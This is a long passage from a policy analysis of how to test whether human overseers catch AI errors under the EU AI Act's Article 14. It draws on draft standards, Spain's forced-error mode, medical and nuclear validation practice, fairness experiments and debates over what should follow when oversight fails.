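Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details that Article 14 leaves open. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request. Once a standard's reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. If such a standard required providers to test overseers, most would probably do so, even though they could try to prove compliance another way.

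According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of them, which covers quality management.

The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, opened it for public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The table of contents DIN has published lists a clause headed "Awareness of automation bias", followed immediately by one headed "Testing for automation bias". The drafters therefore treat awareness and testing as separate subjects, which the Act does not.

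A heading doesn't show whether the test is compulsory, who takes it or what counts as passing. The clause shares a single page with the clause on awareness and the start of the next topic, so it is too short to contain anything like a full test specification. Even one sentence could matter if it required providers to measure how often overseers accept wrong advice, but it would change very little if providers only had to "consider" testing.

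Other headings cover the time available to react, overload, and functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. The draft also has a section on measures deployers carry out. But BSI's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes the document as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A hospital that buys fracture software is not its main audience, although the hospital decides how many X-rays each doctor has to read.

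Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Providers would then have to keep up with new findings. For instance, if better studies confirmed that explanations often fail to help people catch errors, providers would find it harder to present an explanation as their main safeguard. The drawback is that research is mixed, both on explanations and on asking overseers for their own answer before showing them the AI's, so a provider could probably find a study to support almost any design.

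ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was also still a draft when its German comment period ended on 16 February 2026. Following this international guidance would not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act unless the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard.

### Spain's forced error mode

The most concrete official advice comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), which recommends in a guide to Article 14 that high-risk systems include a "forced error mode". In this mode, the system produces some deliberately wrong outputs, and the deployer checks whether staff notice them.

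The agency gives two invented examples. In the first, a system for managing insulin pumps proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to recognise the mistake, mark it and enter the right dose. In the second, a system for awarding social aid proposes an amount that doesn't match a family's income and needs, and an official has to correct it. Both examples require the person to find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one, so they measure the correction rate.

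The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and later for training. Walter's proposal would require the provider to test a sample of users, but here each hospital tests its own doctors with a tool that comes with the software.

AESIA wants the forced-error mode to work only in test environments, because a forced error in live use could lead to a real mistake. This is slightly stricter than the European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist.

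The guide does not specify how many errors to include, how hard they should be to spot or how many of them staff may miss. It also doesn't recommend counting how often staff reject correct advice. Deployers could easily do this, since the mode makes only some outputs wrong and AESIA separately recommends recording the system's proposal and the person's final decision.

The provider also has a conflict of interest, because it designs the forced errors and benefits if customers' staff catch them. The test could be too easy even if the provider is honest, since obvious errors are simpler to program than realistic ones. A hospital can reduce this problem by adding mistakes that the software made on the hospital's archived X-rays.

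The guide is not legally binding. AESIA presents it as provisional advice until the European standards are ready, and plans to update it to reflect the Omnibus. But it shows that at least one national supervisor considers testing people a practical way to meet Article 14.

### Checklists and tests

Most compliance work relies on checklists. Langer and colleagues expect oversight to end up somewhere between a simple checklist and a full experiment. The table compares checklists with experiments.

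| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | An auditor's time, and the work of agreeing on the list | Participants' time, reference answers, and experts to design and analyse the study |
| What it shows well | Whether the conditions for oversight exist | Whether overseers use advice well under the conditions tested |
| What it can miss | Trained people with a working button who still accept errors | Problems that appear only with other people, cases or workloads |
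| Effect of an update | The answers may stay the same even if performance changes | The result may no longer apply |

Adding requirements to a checklist does not necessarily improve it. Langer and colleagues note that one could keep adding them endlessly, such as rules on the overseer's skills or the length of a shift. Each new requirement makes the audit more expensive, and someone still has to know which ones affect performance. For example, a two-hour session limit is useful only if overseers start to miss more errors after about two hours.

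Experiments can provide that knowledge, but their results may not apply to other jobs. Supervising an autonomous vehicle requires long periods of attention, whereas overseeing hiring software may require training in ethical reasoning. Langer and colleagues suggest combining many studies in meta-analyses so that not every company has to start from nothing.

They also worry about small businesses, which often have no compliance department. If the rules are vague, a small company may avoid AI because it can't tell whether using it would be legal. A less careful company could exploit the same vagueness, since almost any arrangement would appear to comply.

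A small organisation can't run a test like the hospitals' 400-hour one. Suppose four doctors at a clinic each read 150 archived X-rays, and 10% of the advice is wrong. The test takes each doctor ten hours and includes 60 errors in total. If the doctors correct 36 of them, the true correction rate is probably between about 48% and 72%, assuming the readings are independent. That range is too wide for the clinic to choose between two versions of a screen. But if the doctors correct only six errors, the clinic clearly has a serious problem.

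Langer and colleagues propose running experiments only when the checklist gives no clear result, but it seems better to use the two methods for different questions. A checklist is the right way to find out whether doctors have the authority to overrule the software and whether the hospital penalises them for doing so, because an experiment can easily hide such pressures. An experiment is needed to find out whether doctors recognise wrong advice, even when every item on the checklist is met.

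Providers and deployers could also share the testing. The provider would run one large study with several kinds of overseer and publish the results. Each deployer would then run a short session with the forced error mode to check that its own staff did not do much worse than the overseers in the study. The clinic's ten hours per doctor would be enough for this, and fewer might be too.

### Medical devices and nuclear control rooms

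Two other fields already test people together with their equipment before use. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approach for medical devices, and the international standard IEC 62366-1 describes a similar process. For nuclear power plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) includes a step called integrated system validation.

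| | Medical devices (FDA) | Nuclear control rooms (NUREG-0711) |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | At least 15 people from each distinct group of intended users | Crews of qualified plant operators, including crews of the minimum permitted size |
| Setting | Realistic simulated use of the final design, after the training that real users would get | A simulator that closely reproduces the control room and the plant's behaviour |
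| Tasks | All critical tasks, meaning those in which a mistake could cause serious harm | A range of scenarios, including normal operation, equipment failures and accidents |
| What counts as a pass | No fixed error rate. The manufacturer investigates the errors and near misses and shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. | The crews meet criteria set in advance. If they fail one, the designers must resolve the problem before the design counts as validated. |

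IEC 62366-1 requires manufacturers to identify the situations in which a user's mistake could cause harm, then to evaluate the finished design in those situations. Manufacturers can concentrate on the situations where the possible harm is most severe. Like the FDA, the standard sets no maximum number of errors and bases the final judgement on an analysis of the remaining risk.

These medical tests are good at revealing design faults. In research the FDA cites, every group of 15 people found at least 90% of an interface's known problems. But 15 people are too few to measure how often errors occur. If all 15 perform a task correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at the same 95% confidence as before. A screen that leads one doctor in ten to accept a dangerous error could therefore pass the test.

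The FDA's approach has another gap in testing advice. It concentrates on mistakes people make with a device, such as misreading a display or pressing the wrong button. A study could show that doctors understand every mark the fracture software makes without showing that they notice when a mark is wrong. The manufacturer could close this gap by treating the detection of wrong output as a critical task and including deliberate errors in the test.

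In the medical method, testers interview participants after the session to find out what caused their mistakes, a step that would improve almost any test of advice. Mistakes that look the same can need different remedies. A doctor who accepted a false "no fracture" might say that she hadn't seen the crack, or that she had seen it but assumed the software was right.

Nuclear validation is closer to what Walter proposes. The scenarios include failures of instruments and displays, so operators have to cope with equipment that misleads them. Testers measure both what the crew does and what happens to the plant, such as whether its temperature stays within safe limits. They also record workload and how well operators understand the situation, which can help explain a failure. NUREG-0711 also calls for a margin of error, because performance may vary more in a real plant than in a simulator.

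The nuclear approach is hard to copy in full. A plant has a small, stable group of operators, and the owner can build a simulator of their control room. A company that sells recruitment software may have thousands of customers, and most of those customers' staff will never meet the software's designers. The medical approach fits this market better because the manufacturer tests only a sample of typical users. The samples would have to be much larger to show how often people catch wrong advice, and each deployer would still have to check its own staff.

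The medical rules could also affect how much of Article 14 applies to medical AI. Under the Omnibus, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements for certain products, including medical devices, if existing EU safety laws protect people at least as well. It has to specify these cases by 2 August 2027. If it considers limiting Article 14 for medical devices, it will have to decide whether a usability test with software that works correctly protects patients as well as oversight that catches the software's mistakes.

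## Can the test work when there is no agreed right answer or the output is too long to check?

The wrist X-ray test works because a later scan can show whether the bone was broken and a doctor can read the software's answer quickly. Many high-risk applications are harder to test. Two recruiters can disagree about an applicant without either being clearly wrong, a lender waits years to learn whether a loan was sound, and a long AI-written report can be right in 78 places and wrong in two. Testers have substitutes for a reference answer in all of these cases, but each substitute misses some important failures.

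### Why one unfair decision can be invisible

To call a decision discriminatory, someone has to judge that it was unjust and that the person's group was the reason. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Bias in Detecting Bias* why both are hard to judge. An overseer who sees one rejected woman often has no agreed standard for what she deserved and can't see how a man with the same record would have fared. The woman may also differ from the successful applicant in other ways that are correlated with gender.

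Suppose hiring software recommends 50 of every 100 qualified men for interview and 40 of every 100 equally qualified women. At the men's rate, ten of the 60 rejected women would have been recommended, but their files may not show which ten. An overseer could read all 60 files and find every rejection defensible. To see the gap, the overseer would have to compare the totals for men and women.

A gap in the totals can also be due to chance. A gap of ten percentage points could easily be chance with 100 men and 100 women, but it is clearly real with 1,000 of each, where the margin of error is about four points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes how early methods compared a single figure with a fixed, often arbitrary threshold, and researchers later turned to confidence intervals and hypothesis tests.

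Checking individual recommendations is therefore a different job from checking for unfair patterns. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates people who correct single outputs in real time from people who study a system's behaviour over days or weeks, and assigns the monitoring of group fairness to the latter. It credits this example to *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), which applies signal detection theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. A test of hiring software should divide the work in the same way, showing individual cases to recruiters and several months of totals to whoever monitors those totals, with an unfair pattern planted in some of the months.

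Langer, Baum and Schlicker add that testers must choose a standard of fairness before they can score whether an overseer has detected unfairness. The choice matters because, as Langer and colleagues note in their paper on compliance testing, the definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once. If 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants hold a licence that the job requires, software that selects everyone with a licence treats equally qualified people alike but selects men at a higher rate. An overseer who evens out the rates corrects an error if fairness means equal selection rates, but introduces one if it means treating equally qualified people alike.

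The provider and the deployer may not share a standard either. Laux and Ruschemeier imagine a provider that sets minimum selection rates for minority groups, and ask whether the employer's overseer would be bound by them. They see a deeper problem in the courts, where the only way to assess the result of a legal procedure is another legal procedure. Testers can check whether a judge noticed that the software had used the wrong criminal record, but they have no independent standard for what the sentence should have been.

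### Professionals advised by a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). First, about 500 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

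The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" AI ignored both traits. The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking and randomly gave them advice from the generic AI, the fair AI or neither. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, knowing each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

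| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved by the applicants recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Points repaid by the applicants bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The professionals working without AI did no better than chance, and AI advice didn't help because professionals mostly ignored it. Even when the AI's grades strongly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one.

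The AI's weak influence still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. The regression results imply that a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. The fair AI removed this preference, but not the German professionals' bias against Italians. The generic AI pushed choices towards men and against Italians. The report is inconsistent about how far it pushed them towards men. Its results section says that the generic AI reduced discrimination against men, while its summary says that it introduced a bias against women. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the researchers' conference paper, agrees with the summary.

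The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. The second is harder to judge because participants followed the AI so rarely that they probably weakened the effects of both its bias and its accuracy.

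The experiment also shows that the choice of reference answer can change whether a recruiter was right to reject the AI's advice. The applicants recommended by the generic AI performed better than those recommended by the fair AI. A recruiter who rejected the generic AI's advice was therefore usually under-relying on it if the standard is performance, but may have been right if the standard is equal treatment. Part of the performance gap may be an artefact, since the researchers did not evaluate the models on a separate set of people, but the two standards would still conflict.

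Ratings of fairness were as unreliable as ratings of trust. The professionals rated the two AIs as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. How much they said they relied on the AI was also unrelated to how often they followed it.

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employer should write this guidance before a test, because testers can't fairly mark a recruiter down for breaking a rule nobody has set.

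### Panels, pairs and agreed errors

Testers can replace the missing reference answer in three main ways.

| Substitute | What counts as a failure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | The final decision differs from what most experts would do | Mistakes and prejudices the experts share |
| Paired cases | Two people who differ only in a protected trait get different decisions | Rules that treat identical people alike but still disadvantage a group |
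| Agreed error types | The overseer accepts advice that breaks a rule everyone accepts | Unfairness that breaks none of the listed rules |

As in the X-ray test, the experts should decide separately and without seeing the AI's advice. Testers should record how the panel split as well as the majority view, because going against a 5–0 vote is more serious than going against a 3–2 vote. They also need to know how often experts agree with each other. If a new expert matches the panel in 80% of cases, an overseer who does the same is performing at expert level. But agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right. Recruiters and bankers with years of experience did no better than chance in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, although its task was unlike their normal work and gave them little information.

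Testers can use paired cases to avoid having to decide what an applicant deserves. They make two versions of an application, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and give them to different recruiters. They plant unfair advice by having the software recommend the man's version more often. If the software recommends 60% of the men's versions and 50% of the women's, and the recruiters invite 57% and 52%, the recruiters have cut the gap from 10 percentage points to 5. Testers also need some pairs in which both versions get equal advice, to see whether the recruiters add a bias of their own.

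This method needs many pairs, because two recruiters often disagree even about identical applications. If they disagree on 40% of pairs, a test with 300 pairs measures the gap to within about seven percentage points, which is too imprecise to tell a five-point gap from none. With 1,600 pairs, the margin is about three points. Paired cases also miss indirect disadvantage. Software that lowers everyone's score for a career break treats the two versions identically, but it will reject more women if women take more breaks.

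The same idea can help overseers at work. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor for people who use an AI system to select university applicants. After each output, the monitor compares the applicant with hypothetical applicants to look for unfair treatment. An overseer reading a single file would not have this comparison. Testers would still have to check whether overseers act on the monitor's warnings. Langer and colleagues also ask whether such a tool is successful if it detects only one kind of unfairness.

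Agreed error types suit welfare decisions, where officials may disagree about a family's needs but can agree on whether the software counted the same wage twice. Jakob and colleagues use a similar approach in an experiment about pay rises. Participants learn a rule that uses three performance scores to determine who deserves a rise. They then see the name, portrait, scores and panel decision for a series of employees, and flag the decisions they suspect of bias. Decisions that follow the rule count as fair, and those that break it count as possible discrimination.

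In their studies, people were much more inclined to suspect discrimination when a decision caused harm, but harm only slightly changed how well they recognised it. They were also more inclined to suspect it when the decision matched a typical case of discrimination, such as a woman being refused a pay rise. A recruiter who looks only for unfairly rejected women may miss an unqualified man recommended in a woman's place. A test should therefore include undeserved recommendations as well as undeserved rejections, with men and women in both groups.

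Fairness, like accuracy, has to be measured in the final decisions. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) points out that unfairness can arise from how people and an algorithm work together, even when the algorithm looks fair by itself.

### Outcomes that come late or depend on the decision

A bank that wants to test its loan officers can't wait five years to see who defaults. It can use a proxy, an earlier result related to default, such as a missed payment in the first six months. In an invented set of 1,000 old loans, 100 borrowers eventually defaulted. Of these, 60 had missed an early payment, but so had 90 of the 900 who repaid in full.

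The proxy missed 40 defaults and raised 90 false alarms, so it is wrong on 130 of the 1,000 loans. If the bank's software judges 90% of loans correctly, it makes 100 mistakes, fewer than the proxy. The bank therefore can't use the proxy to decide which advice was wrong, so it can't calculate a trustworthy correction rate.

The proxy is more useful for comparing groups. Suppose the bank randomly assigns applicants to officers with or without the software, and the software reduces defaults from 10% to 8% of loans. Missed early payments would then fall from 15% to 14%. The proxy would show only half the real improvement, and the bank would need about six times as many loans to detect it reliably as it would if it measured defaults directly. The comparison also works only if missed early payments predict defaults equally well in both groups, which they won't if the software has learned to pick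 people who pay for six months and then stop.

To avoid the wait, the bank could test its officers on applications from six years ago and score their decisions against what happened. But it knows the outcomes only for people who got a loan, the software may have been trained on those same loans, and borrowers may behave differently now.

The Joint Research Centre's design has no missing outcomes because every applicant did the task before anyone chose among them. An employer could do something similar by paying all its applicants to complete a work sample and hiding the results from the recruiters in the test. The employer would then also know how the rejected applicants performed. But a work sample is still a proxy, and an hour of good work doesn't show whether someone will be reliable for years.

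Some decisions change the outcome that testers would use to judge the advice. Software might warn that a child is at risk, leading social workers to help the family. If the child then stays safe, the warning looks like a false alarm, although it may have been right. But if staff watch flagged families more closely, they will find more problems there, which makes the software look more accurate than it is. A randomised trial like the one in Dane County's courts can still measure the average effect of the advice, but it can't show which individual warnings were wrong.

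### Documents that are mostly right

When the advice is a ten-page document, it makes little sense for the overseer to follow or reject it as a whole. The overseer has to keep the good parts and repair the bad ones, so testers should score each fault separately.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospitals use a language model to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. Experts first correct 100 drafts against the patients' records. Testers then plant 400 faults in the corrected drafts, and doctors spend an average of eight minutes reviewing each one.

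| Severity | Example | Planted | Removed | Weight per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Wrong dose of a blood thinner | 40 | 22 | 20 |
| Moderate | Missing follow-up appointment | 120 | 84 | 5 |
| Minor | Wrong date for an old operation | 240 | 216 | 1 |

The doctors removed 322 of the 400 faults, or about 80%, but only 66% of the weighted harm, because the faults they missed were disproportionately severe. If they also introduced two severe faults and six moderate ones while editing, the net reduction in harm falls to 61%. As with gross errors on X-rays, severe faults need a separate result, because a good score on dates could otherwise hide 18 missed severe faults, such as a wrong dose.

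The test should count omissions separately from other errors. A doctor can check a dose in the draft summary by looking it up, but to notice that the summary leaves out an allergy, she may have to read the whole record, which takes nearly as much work as writing the summary herself.

Testers therefore have to measure time as well as faults. They can randomly assign doctors to different time limits and include a group that writes summaries without AI. In the next table, 20 of every 1,000 AI drafts contain a severe fault, which is closer to what a usable system might produce.

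| Method | Minutes per summary | Severe faults left per 1,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor writes it without AI | 18 | 10 |
| Doctor checks the draft quickly | 4 | 14 |
| Doctor checks at a normal pace | 8 | 9 |
| Doctor checks thoroughly | 16 | 3 |

The quick check saves 14 minutes but leaves more severe faults than the old method. The thorough check is much safer but saves only two minutes. With an eight-minute check, the software saves time and is slightly safer than the old method, but that result is of little use if the hospital later gives its doctors only four minutes to check.

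Planted faults include only the kinds that testers thought of. Testers can estimate how many natural faults remain by having two reviewers check the same drafts separately. If one finds 30 faults, the other finds 24 and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together they found 36, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on whether the other found it. Some faults are hard for everyone to find, so the real number remaining is probably higher.

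The same approach works for computer code, and testers can also run the code to confirm that a planted fault causes the intended failure, then run it again to see whether the reviewer's repair works. A reviewer who only reads the code may still miss a security hole that doesn't show up when the code runs normally.

### Agents that ask for permission

Suppose an AI agent that manages hospital appointments asks a person to approve 200 of its actions during a shift. Testers run it in a copy of the booking system, where mistakes can't affect patients, and plant four harmful requests, such as one to cancel an urgent scan.

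A perfect overseer would approve 98% of the requests, while someone who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. Like the override rate, the approval rate is almost useless for measuring the quality of oversight, so testers have to score harmful and harmless requests separately and combine results from many shifts.

They also need to record the time spent on each request. The 200 requests take 50 minutes at 15 seconds each, but six hours and 40 minutes at two minutes each. At the slower pace, the hospital might as well have its staff make the appointments themselves.

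Harm can also come from a series of actions that look harmless one at a time. The agent might ask to open a patient's file, then to copy some notes into a draft, and later to send the draft to an outside clinic. Each request could be reasonable, but together they disclose the wrong patient's history. If testers score only the individual requests, they may find no error. They should plant whole sequences and record whether the overseer prevents the final harm and whether they act before an irreversible step.

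Stopping the agent may not be enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, as a form of effective oversight. That person must understand the situation well enough to take control safely. The test should therefore require overseers to finish the job after stopping the agent. An overseer who correctly stops it halfway through moving 60 appointments, but can't tell which ones it has already moved, has caught the error without preventing all the harm.

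The hospital can reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. Overseers would have more time for each request, but the protection they provide would depend on whether the agent's developers had classified the actions correctly. Testers should therefore plant some harmful actions among those that need no approval and see whether anyone notices them in the logs. Even then, a good result when the agent handles appointments is weak evidence about what would happen when the same agent orders medicines.

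## What should follow when a system fails the test?

A failed test shows that certain people, using certain software under certain conditions, did not handle its advice well enough. It does not show whether to change the people, the software or the conditions. Walter's policy brief proposes limiting or prohibiting the failed oversight, while his article for The Parliament Magazine proposes keeping the system out of use. Regulators could also order a redesign, or allow the system only for cases that overseers handle well.

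| Response | When it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign and retest | The right answer is often available, but the final decision misses it | A bad design eventually passes by luck |
| Restrict the use | Overseers fail on a kind of case that staff can recognise in advance | Staff use the system on those cases anyway |
| Remove the human | The software does better alone, on dangerous errors as well as on average | Nobody notices when it starts to fail in a new way |
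| Refuse deployment | No arrangement is good enough, or the use is wrong in itself | People stay with an older method that is worse |

### Redesigning, restricting or refusing

A medical trial from April 2026, reported in the since-updated preprint *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), is a good argument for redesign. In the trial, 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six written cases based on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists: two without AI, two with the language model GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians often left out the model's good recommendations. If they had added everything the model recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the model's own advice. A screen that lists which of the model's recommendations are missing from a draft plan might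 recover some of that lost improvement.

A provider that keeps retesting can eventually pass by luck. If a useless design has a 5% chance of passing, a provider that tries ten such designs has a 40% chance of passing at least once. Regulators should therefore ask how many designs the provider has tried and require new cases for each test.

Restricting the system can work better than either using it everywhere or refusing it. Suppose the wrist X-ray software reads children's bones badly, and a test gives these invented results:

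| Right decisions | Doctors alone | Software alone | Doctors with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 adults | 7,360 | 7,760 | 7,800 |
| 2,000 children | 1,800 | 1,640 | 1,700 |
| Total | 9,160 | 9,400 | 9,500 |

Doctors with the software have the best total, so the system would pass a test that measured only the average. But the software leads doctors to make 100 more mistakes on children. If the hospitals use it only for adults, they get 9,600 right decisions.

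This restriction is easy to follow because staff know each patient's age. "Use the software only on easy X-rays" would be much harder to follow, since a doctor may not know that an X-ray is difficult until she has misread it. Testers who compare enough groups of patients will find one with poor results by chance, so they should confirm the pattern on new cases.

The restriction can instead depend on the software's confidence. According to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a study of 227 radiologists in which AI help did not improve average accuracy on chest X-rays. Advice worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and advice the AI was unsure about did harm. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when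 they were unsure. Clinicians would not check the cases the AI read, so they would not catch a mistake it was confident about.

Some systems are too inaccurate for human review to fix. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, which Michigan used to detect benefit fraud. It accused people and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. When a person reviewed the accusations, 44% were still wrong. Review may not explain the whole difference, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. Either way, an agency shouldn't take people's wages based on accusations that are wrong nearly half the time. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud decision, but with a 44% error rate, that was not enough.

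Refusing a failed system also has a downside, because people still need decisions. In the wrist example, refusing the software altogether would result in 440 fewer right decisions than using it only for adults. A regulator should therefore compare a failed system with whatever would replace it.

### Green's argument for justifying the algorithm first

MIDAS illustrates the worry that legal rules on oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that most research contradicts their assumption that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes.

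Green's second objection follows from the first. If people can't catch a system's mistakes, a rule requiring oversight gives false reassurance and makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm. It also moves the blame from the leaders who bought the system to the staff who use it. After the wrongful facial recognition arrest that Walter cites, Detroit's police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies that sold the system more responsible than the detectives.

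He finds the same problem in a 2016 judgment by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and the court wanted that benefit without letting the score influence the result.

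Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. First, an agency would have to explain in a written report why it should use the algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The evidence would come from experiments with lay people and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. Second, the public or an elected body would review the report and have to approve it before the agency could use the algorithm. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

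Green's answer depends on the decision as well as the algorithm. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, the algorithm should decide mostly or entirely alone. If it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone by default and use the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

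Walter replies that oversight sometimes does prevent harm, citing the child welfare study in Allegheny County, and that lawmakers should keep it wherever tests show that it works. But he wrongly describes Green as wanting to abandon it. Green writes that the correct response is "not to simply abandon human oversight", and he cites the Allegheny study himself, alongside research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. Walter's main proposal, a test before deployment, is close to one that Green had already made.

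Walter and Green still disagree about what a good result would settle. Suppose police officers catch every false match by a facial recognition system. The system would pass the oversight test under Walter's proposal. Green would still ask whether the police should be scanning faces at all, and he thinks better oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose. This is a strong argument for asking about a system's purpose before paying for a test. It is less clear who should answer that question outside government, since a private employer has no equivalent of a city council. Public approval can also become a formality if the council gets a long technical report and has nobody who can check it.

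### What is the human there to do?

A test can show that overseers don't improve accuracy, but lawmakers may want a person involved for other reasons. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person could fill. The last column of the table shows what we can learn about each role from an accuracy test.

| Role | What the person does | Can an accuracy test judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, bias, and advice that doesn't fit the individual | Yes, if the cases include these problems |
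| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system in an emergency | Only if testers simulate emergencies |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | No |
| Dignitary | Shows respect for the person affected | No |
| Accountability | Bears legal or moral responsibility | No, though it can show whether blame would be fair |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that someone has done something about the risk | No, though it can show that the protection is empty |
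| Friction | Slows the system down | No, but testers can measure the delay |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | No |
| Interface | Helps others to use the system | Partly, by checking what the person enters or explains |

A defendant may have good reason to want a judge who can listen and explain the sentence, even if the judge's changes to an algorithm's recommendations make predictions of reoffending slightly worse. Crootof and colleagues describe two versions of this argument from dignity. In the strong version, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it. In the weaker version, the person has to do something useful, such as consider individual circumstances or let the defendant contest the decision. A test can't refute the strong version, but it is relevant to the weaker one, because a judge who approves every recommendation in ten seconds isn't considering individual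 circumstances.

Crootof and colleagues use the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system without having any real power over it. If a hospital learns that its doctors catch only a fifth of the software's errors and still makes them sign every result, it is using them as liability sponges. The failed test would then be evidence against the hospital, because the hospital knew that the signatures offered little protection.

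Crootof and colleagues want regulators to state the person's role, or to make designers state it. The regulators or designers should do this before the test, because otherwise a provider whose overseers fail to correct errors can claim afterwards that the overseers were there to protect dignity.

### When the AI does better alone

The case for removing the human is strongest when the software alone beats the person and software together. Several recent medical studies report this. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, physicians with AI help scored below leading language models alone. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) describes a study of 81 orthopaedic physicians and 307 patients. The AI system alone scored 76.4% on one type of diagnostic question, while unaided physicians averaged between 52.5% and 60.9%, depending on experience. Every experience group improved with the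 system's help, but none of the groups did better than the system alone.

The pattern does not hold in every study. In the Spanish simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues, assisted doctors did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but the estimate was so imprecise that either could have been much better. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies by Liu and colleagues. In some studies, teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone, but this happened less often than expected.

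One reply is that these studies make the wrong comparison. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the question for clinical practice is whether physicians do better with AI than without it. That is the right question for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, especially if the law requires a doctor anyway. But the answer doesn't show whether the doctors' changes to the AI's advice help patients. If they don't, some patients are worse off because of oversight meant to protect them.

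A better reply is that the scores may exaggerate the AI's advantage. Wu and colleagues graded written plans against long lists of suitable actions, and their automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. A doctor could lose points for not writing down an obvious step, such as booking a follow-up visit, whereas language models tend to spell everything out. The physicians also couldn't examine the patient or ask questions.

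Average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested software that looks for a dangerous bowel blockage on children's X-rays. The software found 81.7% of the blockages and correctly cleared 81.7% of the children without one. Three radiologists using it found only 47.6% of the blockages but correctly cleared 93% of the children without one. If 100 of 1,000 children had the blockage, the results would be as follows.

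| | Right decisions | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 817 | 18 | 165 |
| Radiologists with software | 885 | 52 | 63 |

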